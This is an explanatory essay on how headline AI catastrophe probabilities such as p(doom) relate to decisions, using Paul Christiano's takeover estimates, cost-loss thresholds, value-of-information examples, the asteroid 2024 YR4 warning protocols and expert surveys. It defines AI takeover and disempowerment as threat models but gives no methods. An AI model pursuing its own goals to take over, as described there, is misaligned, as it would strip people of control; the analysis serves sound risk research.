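# When headline catastrophe probabilities change decisions

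## What a headline catastrophe probability says and leaves out

A headline catastrophe probability is one overall chance that a disaster will happen by some date, averaged over everything people might do about it. Scientists, executives and campaigners offer such numbers for pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. For artificial intelligence, the number is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Governments, companies and funders, however, have to choose among particular actions. The amount an action would change the chance of disaster, called its intervention effect, is a different quantity from the chance itself.

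The estimates Paul Christiano gave in November 2026 show how much a single headline probability can leave out. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke as a private citizen. According to the transcript in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), the interviewer asked him how likely AI systems were to take over or disempower humanity. He answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He attached no condition to this headline probability, so it covers futures in which developers slow down as well as those in which they do not.

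He also said that if developers moved full speed ahead, without precautions that would significantly slow them, the risk would be "significantly more than" 10%. That figure is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another is true. It is written P(A|B) and defined as the probability that A and B both happen, divided by the probability of B. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow. This is also a conditional probability, but of AI that is far better than people at almost everything existing, whether or not it takes over. If a takeover within the year required superintelligence, the chance of takeover under the same condition would be at most one third.

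A headline averages over conditions like these. Write T for a takeover within the year and F for development at full speed. Then

P(T) = P(T|F) × P(F) + P(T|not F) × P(not F).

Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that developers will go at full speed, and puts the risk at 18% if they do and 2% if they don't. Another puts the risk at 10% either way. Both report 10%, so the headline doesn't show that they disagree about whether speed matters. That is the question a regulator considering slowing developers down would most want them to answer. Christiano's own estimates also vary with the assumed conditions. In 2023 he put the chance that human-built AI would take over at 15% overall, and at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it, though he conceded that "no effort" was hard to define.

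Others dropped some of this detail when they repeated the November numbers. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Christiano accurately, but its headline changes his "more like 10% than 1%" to "about 10%". His phrase indicates only an order of magnitude. It fits anything above 5.5% on an ordinary scale, or above about 3% on a logarithmic one, which people often have in mind when they compare 10% with 1%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), opens with a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" if development continues at top speed, which keeps the condition but omits the time period.

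### Which disaster, and by when

The 50% came from a lecture Christiano gave in Toronto a week before the podcast. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continued as rapidly as possible. By his definition, AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" in a takeover, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, but the definition doesn't require deaths. The article's subheading, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim about a different event. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported the three-year warning without the definition or the condition, so readers of that article learned only that the risk was high.

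"Doom" is even less precise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that the word generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and it identifies no standard method for calculating p(doom). Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define the same three endpoints. Extinction means that no living human remains. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive. Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, which could happen amid material prosperity. The endpoints can overlap, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast and still report very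 different values of p(doom) if only one of them counts a comfortable but powerless humanity as doom.

Christiano tried to clear up this confusion in 2023 by publishing separate probabilities for separate events, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces. He gave 22% for an AI takeover, with 15% from systems that humans build and 7% from later systems that AI builds. He gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war. His largest figure, 46%, was for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future". This is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for deaths without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments made during rapid change.

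| When given | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover | no date given | none | 22% |
| 2023 | Most humans die | ten years from powerful AI | none | 20% |
| 2023 | Future irreversibly messed up | ten years from powerful AI | none | 46% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | one year | none | nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | one year | developers go full speed | significantly more than 10% |
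| November 2026 | AI takeover | three years | development as fast as possible | about 50% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence exists | one year | no slowdown | perhaps one in three |

Even the widest of these categories has disputed boundaries. One reader objected that a dictatorship supported by AI might last a thousand years and then end, which would be neither a good future nor an irreversibly bad one.

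People still merged the separate figures. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists 50% as Christiano's estimate of "the risk of human extinction". His closest figure is the 46%, and less than half of that involves most people dying. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, including some outcomes that people survive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar mistake by giving one in six as his probability of human extinction by 2100. How much these mistakes matter depends on how someone uses the number. A funder comparing bunkers with better oversight of AI companies would care a great deal whether a 46% risk was mostly a risk of death.

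A catastrophe probability depends on the period it covers as much as on the event. A constant yearly risk that added up to 50% over three years would be about 21% a year, since 0.79 cubed is roughly one half. Christiano said in Toronto that much of the risk lies beyond the coming year, so his figure for the first year at top speed should be somewhat below 21%, which is roughly consistent with "significantly more than 10%". Someone who saw only "about 10%" and "a coin flip", without the periods, might think he had changed his mind within the week.

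Comparing this with his 2023 figures is harder. Those for mass death and a lost future count from when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so turning them into a chance by 2030 or 2050 requires a second forecast, of when that will happen. The 22% for takeover allowed for whatever people would do to prevent one, whereas the newer 50% assumes that they do not slow down. He has plainly become more worried, since he now puts the risk at something like 10% in a single year, but it would be wrong to say that his estimate rose from 22% to 50%.

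### What kind of probability this is

Christiano's estimates express his own confidence, which philosophers call subjective probability. Nobody arrived at these figures by counting past cases, because there is no record of how often civilisations have lost control to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes subjective probability from how strongly the evidence supports a claim and from physical chance, such as the chance that a radium atom will decay within a given time. Two people can hold different subjective probabilities without either having miscalculated.

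The classic analysis defines degrees of belief more precisely in terms of betting. Someone's degree of belief in an event is 10% if ten cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens. This definition also gives a test of consistency. Suppose a forecaster gives 15% to takeover by human-built AI and 7% to takeover by later AI, the two being mutually exclusive, but only 20% to takeover of either kind. An opponent could sell the forecaster the two separate bets for 22 cents, buy the combined bet back for 20, and keep two cents whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and only someone whose probabilities obey the usual rules is safe from one. But the rules constrain little more than how a person's probabilities fit together, so someone who says 1% and someone who says 50% can both pass the test.

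Interpreting probabilities as betting prices is harder for catastrophes, because the winner may not survive to collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Philosophers usually reply that what matters is the price a person considers fair, even if no one pays it. Frank Ramsey, who developed the subjective view in the 1920s, described probability as a measurement of belief "qua basis of action". On that view, a sincere 10% should affect what the person is prepared to do.

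A headline probability may stand for a range. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, and asked readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure. Numbers this imprecise are not a safe basis for a decision that would change between 40% and 50%.

Some critics would keep headline catastrophe probabilities out of government altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that putting a number on speculation gives it undeserved authority. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends explicit probabilities because they let others see over time which forecasters were right. This defence is weaker for forecasts of takeover within a year. If no takeover has happened by November 2027, someone who had said 10% will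 have given that outcome a 90% chance, and someone who had said 1% will have given it 99%, so the evidence will favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.1. The forecast of superintelligence is easier to score, but it is conditional on developers not slowing down, so it can't be scored if they do. Accountability therefore has to come mainly from forecasts of smaller and nearer events, and it is unclear how far skill at those carries over. The critics address whether such probabilities *should* guide policy, but finding out whether they do requires a test.

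### When a number changes a decision

A number changes a decision if the person would have chosen differently had the number been different and everything else the same. Research on how officials use evidence relies on much the same idea. Landry's *Climbing the Ladder* describes "instrumental use" as cases where a study leads people to decisions "that would not have been made otherwise".

The test needs to specify which different number to use. Almost any AI policy would look different if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, so the useful comparison is between probabilities that informed people actually hold. Their disagreement matters to a decision only if the threshold probability, the chance above which an action is worth taking, falls within the range of their estimates. If a minister would fund the same programme at 2% and at 40%, a dispute between people who hold those two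 values has no bearing on the funding decision.

A number can also have an effect by drawing attention to a problem. Carol Weiss argued in 1977 that officials use research less to reach solutions than to "orient themselves to problems", and Conaway, whose career has spanned research and education policy, thinks this is far more common than direct use. A warning of 10% may get officials' attention when a warning without a figure would not, but 5% or 20% would have worked just as well. That attention can lead to a decision later, but by then officials will usually have other information, and the original figure may no longer play any part.

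Justification is an even weaker form of influence. Someone who has already made a decision picks a supporting estimate and cites it to persuade others. The estimate may sway them and help the policy survive a vote or a board meeting, but it did not influence the person who cited it.

Each effect would leave different evidence. Evidence that a number changed a choice could be a cut-off the decision-maker set in advance, minutes showing that the preferred option switched when the estimate moved, or an experiment in which comparable officials given different figures made different choices. Evidence that a number drew attention would be hearings, new staff or research funding soon after a prominent estimate, with little difference between the responses to large and moderate estimates. Signs that a number served as justification include a decision made before the number appeared, selective quotation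 from a wide range of estimates, and a policy that continues unchanged after its supporting figure is revised. None of this evidence is conclusive, because a decision may have two sufficient reasons, so that removing either would have changed nothing, and people often describe their own motives inaccurately.

Company leaders' decisions to keep developing AI do not show whether their own risk estimates influenced them. *The Economics of p(doom)* observes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had mentioned risks of about 10–25% and yet stayed on a path of "unabated AI development". An executive might carry on at 20% but stop at 60%, in which case the number matters but has not crossed the threshold. Another might believe that rivals would build the same systems anyway, so that stopping would barely alter the risk. No plausible number would change that executive's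 decision, because it depends on the effect of stopping.

Constantin reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If the companies later had to slow down for safety, an adversary could use the stolen methods to get ahead. He thinks better security would take months to put in place, possibly six to twelve. His argument depends on how easily outsiders could steal the work and on what a pause would gain. The one-year estimate makes his advice more urgent, and it is no doubt why a podcast remark became a news story, but he did not say whether he would recommend anything different if the estimate were 3%.

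## When a probability changes the best choice

Christiano's advice that companies stop improving their training algorithms would be right at a 10% chance of catastrophe and wrong at 3% only if the threshold for following it lay between the two. That threshold, like the one for any other action, depends on the action's downsides, how bad the catastrophe would be, and how much of the risk the action removes.

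Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p if nobody takes the action. The action costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk, which leaves a probability of p(1 − r). Without the action, the expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is pL. With it, the expected total is C + p(1 − r)L. The action is therefore worth taking when

p × r × L > C, or equivalently p > C/(rL).

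The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold probability, and the product p × r is the intervention effect. If L = 1,000 and C = 20, in any common unit, an action that halves the risk has a threshold of 20/500, or 4%. If the action removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 20%, and someone who puts the risk at 10% should refuse it. If it removes a hundredth, the threshold is 200%, so the action would not be worth taking even if catastrophe were certain. Because each action has its own threshold, no single value of p(doom) is enough to justify "doing something".

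The p in this formula is the risk if nobody takes the action, whereas a headline probability averages the risks with and without the action, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose a government is 90% likely to adopt a measure that would cut a 20% risk to 10%. The headline probability is then 11%, and anyone who put 11% into the formula would undervalue the measure by almost half.

### The cost-loss model

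The formula extends a rule from weather forecasting called the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström. *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* reports that Ångström distinguished forecast users by the ratio of the cost of protection to the value at risk.

In the original model protection is complete, so r is 1 and the threshold is C/L. A council that grits its roads pays C whether or not ice forms. If it doesn't grit, it pays nothing on a mild night and L on an icy one. When the chance of ice is q, not gritting costs qL on average, so the council should grit whenever q is above C/L. Richardson cites published estimates of this ratio: 0.125 for winter road gritting, 0.03 for drying raisins outdoors and between 0.01 and 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft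 should carry. If the chance of bad weather rose from 5% to 10%, the council still wouldn't grit, the raisin growers would already have covered their crop, and only airlines with a ratio between 0.05 and 0.10 would change their decision.

The same forecast can therefore be valuable to one person and worthless to another. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead for the northern winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have given them, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. The saving is largest for users whose ratio equals the ordinary frequency of the event, since without a forecast they have no reason to prefer either option. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users because each user could apply a different threshold.

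The model's limits matter for catastrophes. It minimises average expense over many occasions, but a civilisation can't average its losses over many extinctions. It also assumes that users can put a price on every outcome and care only about the average. To address these limits, Richardson replaces money with utility, a measure of how good or bad an outcome is for the person deciding, which can give extra weight to ruinous losses. The rule keeps the same form, but L becomes a value judgement that can't be checked against financial accounts.

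### What it is worth to find out

Anyone who is unsure about p or r can ask what it would be worth to find out before choosing. Raiffa (2007) recalls becoming convinced in the 1950s that classical statistics was the wrong approach to making decisions, and publishing *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* with Robert Schlaifer in 1961. Ronald Howard published "Information Value Theory" in 1966. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells Howard's main example, in which a construction company is bidding for a government contract that will go to the lowest bidder. A spy could reveal the lowest rival bid. The company could then bid just below it, or stay out if it was less than the work would cost. The company should pay the spy at most the average amount by which this information would raise its profit.

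A lecture from Linköping University's *The value of information* gives an equivalent definition. Perfect information is worth the expected loss from the best action available without it. The loss is how much worse that action turns out than the best choice in hindsight. If that action would be best whatever the answer, the information is worth nothing.

Suppose that for the earlier action, with L = 1,000 and C = 20, p is either 10% or 20% and r is either 0.1 or 0.5, with each value equally likely and p and r independent. The averages are 15% and 0.3, so acting prevents an expected loss of 45 at a cost of 20. The expected net gain is 25, so someone who has to choose now should act.

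Learning p first is worth nothing, even though one estimate is twice the other, because acting is the best choice in both cases. Its net gain is 10 if p is 10% and 40 if p is 20%. Learning r could change the choice. If r is 0.5, acting has a net gain of 55. If r is 0.1, acting costs 20 and prevents a loss of only 15, so doing nothing saves 5. There is a 50% chance that r is 0.1, so learning r is worth 2.5.

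Now let p be either 0.1% or 25%, close to what sceptical and worried forecasters say about AI. The average is 12.55%, and acting without further information has a net gain of 17.65. If p turns out to be 0.1%, acting would prevent a loss of only 0.3, so doing nothing saves 19.7. Learning p is therefore worth half of 19.7, or about 9.9. If r turns out to be 0.1, acting would prevent a loss of 12.55, so doing nothing saves 7.45 and learning r is worth about 3.7.

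| Learned before choosing | Expected net gain if p is 10% or 20% | Expected net gain if p is 0.1% or 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 17.65 |
| p only | 25 | 27.5 |
| r only | 27.5 | 21.4 |
| Both | 27.5 | 27.5 |

With r at its average of 0.3, the threshold is 6.7%. Moving from 10% to 20% doesn't change the best choice, because both are above the threshold, but moving from 0.1% to 25% does. The size of the gap between two estimates is a poor guide to whether it matters, since 7% and 90% lead to the same choice. The choice does change between 6% and 7%, but settling which is right would be worth only 0.5, because the two options are almost equally good that close to the threshold.

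The example assumes that p and r are independent, but for AI they may not be. Someone may think catastrophe is likely because the problem is hard, and expect most countermeasures to fail for the same reason. Suppose that in the first example the person who says 20% believes that r is 0.1, while the person who says 10% believes that it is 0.5. The action then prevents an expected loss of 20 by the first person's estimates, which only equals its cost, and 50 by the second's, so the person who thinks catastrophe is more likely has less reason to act.

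### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025 a headline probability did trigger action under a rule fixed in advance. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies endorsed by the United Nations, had already agreed how it would respond to a threatening asteroid. So had the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), in which space agencies plan possible missions. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets three thresholds. IAWN should issue a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. Preparations on the ground should begin when the chance is above 10%, for objects larger than 20 metres that could hit within 20 years. Space agencies should start planning missions when the chance is above 1%, for objects larger than 50 metres that could hit within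 50 years.

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Early estimates put its diameter at 40–90 metres, and it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reconstructs what happened next from interviews and about 900 emails.

| Date | Chance of impact | What followed |
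|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | Three orbit-calculation centres checked their results with one another |
| 21–22 January 2025 | 0.5–0.99%, depending on the centre | NASA's asteroid officer warned a superior that the 1% level might be near |
| 28 January | 1.2% | NASA notified its leadership and other US agencies |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notified the UN space office, which informed member states the next day |
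| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG judged it premature to recommend missions |
| 6 February | 1.9% | The European Space Agency (ESA) asked whether a NASA spacecraft could take a look |
| 18 February | 3.1% | No new formal step, as the next trigger was 10% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | Observers kept watching to confirm the fall |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN gave the all-clear |

The 29 January notice, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), was the first the network had sent outside an exercise. The figure for 20 February comes from Sky at Night Magazine, but IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) dates the fall below 1% to 21 February.

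This is strong evidence that the probability changed what people did, because the cut-off existed before the asteroid was discovered. The danger at 1.2% was barely greater than at 0.99%, but only the higher figure led to formal notification. The much larger rise from 1.3% to 3.1% led to no further notice. IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) records that members had already agreed to write to the UN next if the chance rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in about April.

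SMPAG describes the 1% level as a compromise between being "overly alarmist" and warning too late, and as a figure that governments and the public can understand. Nobody derived it from costs and losses, but a rough figure is good enough here because sending a notice costs very little, so the true threshold is probably well below 1%. Preparing towns for an impact costs more and has a higher trigger of 10%. SMPAG says effective preparation depends on knowing which strip of the Earth's surface is at risk, and that this is possible once the chance of impact reaches 10%.

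The rule had less influence on the costlier decision. SMPAG met on 31 January to consider the asteroid because the chance of impact was above 1% and the diameter might exceed 50 metres. On its website, SMPAG gave its trigger levels and then concluded that it was "too early to take immediate action". Borzych notes that the thresholds are guidance, and that both NASA and SMPAG preferred to wait until late April or May. By then astronomers would have nearly all the data they could get before 2028. Those data could easily reverse the choice, and planners would lose little time by waiting for them. IAWN had told the UN that the chance might climb to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall below 1%.

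The same reasoning settled ESA's question about the spacecraft, a NASA probe called Lucy. Its images might have made the orbit estimate ten times more precise, but even studying the idea further would have involved significant cost and risk. Ground telescopes could achieve the same improvement within a month, so nobody made a formal request.

The February rise was also less alarming than it looked. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explains that new observations shrink the region containing all the asteroid's possible paths. While the Earth is inside that region, it takes up a growing share of it, so the impact probability rises. The probability then usually drops to zero when the region no longer includes the Earth. A sound estimate of 1.3% that must end at either 0% or 100% can have up to a 42% chance of reaching 3.1% on the way (1.3 divided by 3.1). An official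 who treated each increase as a trend would have overreacted.

Several features made this hazard suitable for a fixed trigger. Three centres used the same observations to calculate the probability separately, and their peak estimates, from 2.3% to 3.1%, were all between the 1% and 10% triggers. Human choices could not affect the asteroid's path unless someone launched a mission, so the headline figure was also the probability of impact if no one acted. New data settled the matter within weeks. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject existential risk probabilities in AI policy, make an exception for asteroids because an impact is a purely physical process. The director of the UN space office, quoted in Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*, called the episode the first real-time test of the world's planetary defence protocols. The episode tested the warning system much more than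 the ability to respond. A NASA team later found that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could in theory have reached the asteroid in early 2027, but the engineer who led the analysis said that current technology could not produce a mission so quickly. Had the chance of impact stayed high, the decision would have depended on which responses were still feasible.

The asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon reached 4.3% in June 2025, higher than its chance of hitting the Earth had ever been. But IAWN issued no formal notice, because its responsibilities don't extend to lunar impacts. Astronomers ruled out a collision with the Moon too in March 2026, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

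### Judging forecasts by the decisions they change

Few forecasts come with an agreed probability at which to act, and the people who receive them often have very different thresholds. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers weekly forecasts of when continuous monsoon rain would begin in their area. Farmers who plant after the first showers can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. A 30% chance of such a false start may be too much for a family that depends entirely on its harvest, but acceptable to one with a member working in town. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends giving farmers the probabilities and letting them decide. It also proposes judging such forecasts by whether farmers change what they do.

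One season can't show whether farmers who receive forecasts earn more than those who don't, which would be the more obvious test. Suppose a good forecast gives an 80% chance of a regional flood, farmers pay for precautions, and the flood doesn't come. An experiment that year would show only the cost of the precautions, however many farmers took part. Forecasts can also lower average income and still leave farmers better off. A farmer warned of drought might sensibly buy hardier seed with a lower expected yield, much as a householder buys insurance. Changed decisions are also easier to detect than changed incomes, which depend on many other things.

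Aitken and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the number of farmers who can expect to benefit is at least as large as the average number who change a decision after a single forecast. First, the forecasts must be well calibrated, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Second, they must include whatever relevant information farmers believe the forecaster has already used. In one region, historical records alone put the chance of the monsoon arriving in the week after 26 June at 9%, but farmers there who had noticed that the rains were late should already have put it at about 42%. A new forecast of 40% would seem very informative compared with the 9% figure, but those farmers would learn almost nothing from it. The third condition is mostly technical and rules out farmers who switch between equally good options.

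The paper's own results for 2025 concern accuracy, and it relies on earlier research for evidence that farmers act on such forecasts. Its proposal only partly fits catastrophe probabilities, because nobody can check whether estimates of the probability of human extinction are well calibrated. If a new estimate changes a ministry's decision, that shows only that the estimate had influence, and an inflated estimate could lead the ministry to a worse choice.

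### When the loss is enormous

The threshold C/(rL) shrinks towards zero as L grows, which seems to mean that a bad enough catastrophe justifies almost any precaution. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this use of expected losses in the debate about AI. They observe that some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent every future life, which would make preventing it everyone's top priority however unlikely it was. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance that God exists makes belief rational, because wrongly not believing would bring an infinite loss. They add that even if we count only the billions of people at risk today, a 1% chance of catastrophe would still appear to justify measures as drastic as stopping AI development.

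That last step leaves out r, the fraction of the risk that the measure would remove. Suppose someone values 8 billion lives at $1 million each, which makes the loss L $8,000 trillion, and considers a programme that costs $1 trillion. If the programme would remove a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 0.125%, and a 1% risk easily justifies it. If it would remove only a thousandth, the threshold is 12.5%, and a 1% risk is far too low. So even when the possible loss is this large, anyone proposing a drastic measure still has to show that it would remove enough of the risk.

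If the loss is infinite, the formula breaks down, because every action that reduces the risk at all is worth any price. A society that could afford only one of two such actions would still have to choose, and it would sensibly choose the one that reduces the risk more. Since p and L are the same for both, that is the action with the larger r, whatever the headline probability is.

Some actions might also increase the risk. The traditional reply to Pascal is that a different god might punish believers, and a precaution against AI could backfire in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development would probably raise existential risk. If so, r is negative, and a higher p strengthens the case against restrictions. One reader of their essay replied that anyone who finds the forecasts unreliable should also hesitate to say confidently that restrictions would make things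 worse. That is a fair point, but Narayanan and Kapoor promised a separate argument for their claim, and they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. They favour policies that are compatible with many different risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. In the formula, such policies have a threshold below the whole range of estimates, so the dispute over p doesn't affect whether to adopt them. The reader wanted these policies to be helpful at high levels of risk as well.

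The comparison with Pascal is a serious objection to reorganising society over a one-in-a-billion chance, but it fits Christiano's estimate less well. That estimate is nearer 10% than 1%, and people routinely take precautions against risks in that range, including icy roads. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger complaint is that such estimates have no sound basis, which would be as much of a problem if the stakes were modest. Some regulators set a limit on the risk they will tolerate, which avoids putting a price on disaster.

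A second reader used another asteroid example to raise a different difficulty. If people would certainly deflect any large asteroid heading for the Earth, the overall chance of extinction by asteroid is close to zero, but people still need to prepare. The solution is to estimate the risk without human action. That doesn't work for AI, because without human action there would be no AI. Forecasters also can't easily imagine companies making AI more capable without making it more controllable, since customers want systems that do as they ask. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI policy. That conclusion is too strong, because the formula only requires an estimate of p without the one measure under consideration, while everyone else behaves as they otherwise would.

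## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

For AI, the p in the formula can only come from people's judgement, and two large projects have asked people for headline probabilities. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and skilled generalist forecasters tried to change one another's minds.

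### The AI Impacts survey

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues, and found working email addresses for 18,459 people. Of these, 15% answered at least one question. The invitation offered $50 and gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part.

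For one question, respondents assumed that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These three questions differed in the cause or the period. The medians and means below also appear in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

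| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of machines outperforming people is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

People usually quote the median of 5%, but the means are much larger because a minority of respondents gave high answers. Someone who compares expected losses and trusts every respondent equally would average their probabilities, which gives about 16% for the question about AI advances with no time limit. In the earlier example, where L = 1,000 and C = 20, an action that removes a fifth of the risk has a threshold of 10%. The action is therefore worth taking at the mean but not at the median.

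The wording also makes the figures hard to interpret. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that the fraction may be low. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments.

### How much the wording matters

In both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. It should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. The 2023 means differ by about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a particular cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The "extremely bad" category had the lowest mean, even though it covers more than extinction and assumes that very capable AI exists. Respondents had to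 divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered that figure.

Forecasts of timing varied even more. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within a fixed number of years, and half estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach a fixed level. The median time until a 50% chance was 34 years in the first group and 17 in the second. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups and got a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents estimated when machines could do every *occupation*, which is almost the same thing, and their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2116.

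The largest framing effect appeared in surveys of the public. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute study that asked 912 college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain people to stay close to numbers they have just seen.

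Grace doubts that AI researchers' 5% likewise stands for a tiny probability, because someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would more naturally type 0 or 1. She also knew of no other study that had found the effect. Her argument makes a drop to 1 in 30 million implausible for this group, but it doesn't establish how far their answers would fall with the same prompt. A fall as large as the graduates' would take the estimate below almost any threshold.

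Critics have also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond, but the evidence for this is weak. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and only 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had given the subject little or no thought, and could at most recall it coming up in a few conversations, gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. This counts against a biased sample, but it also makes the overall median less impressive. Among those who had thought about the subject a lot, the median was 9%.

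The estimates also did not produce agreement about what to do. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. But 70% wanted society to give more priority to safety research, probably because it costs relatively little, so even a low probability of catastrophe can justify it. Slowing AI would cost much more, and people disagree about whether it would help.

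### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her tables include forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

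The AI Impacts survey took about 15 minutes, while participants in the tournament spent months on their answers. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts, then worked in teams to revise their forecasts and reasons. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

Rewarding accuracy is difficult when a question concerns extinction by 2100. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and whoever predicted the others best received the highest score. The method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth, and that looking for the truth is also their best way to predict what other careful people will answer. In earlier tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies, it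 produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either assumption holds for extinction by AI. With so little evidence, extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. And since the tournament's medians are now public, participants in a repeat could score well by copying them with small adjustments. The estimates would then converge even if nobody had learned anything.

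The scores are also hard to interpret. Participants who scored well tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, though that group contained only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar suggests this may be because superforecasters belong to a small social circle whose members often discuss forecasts.

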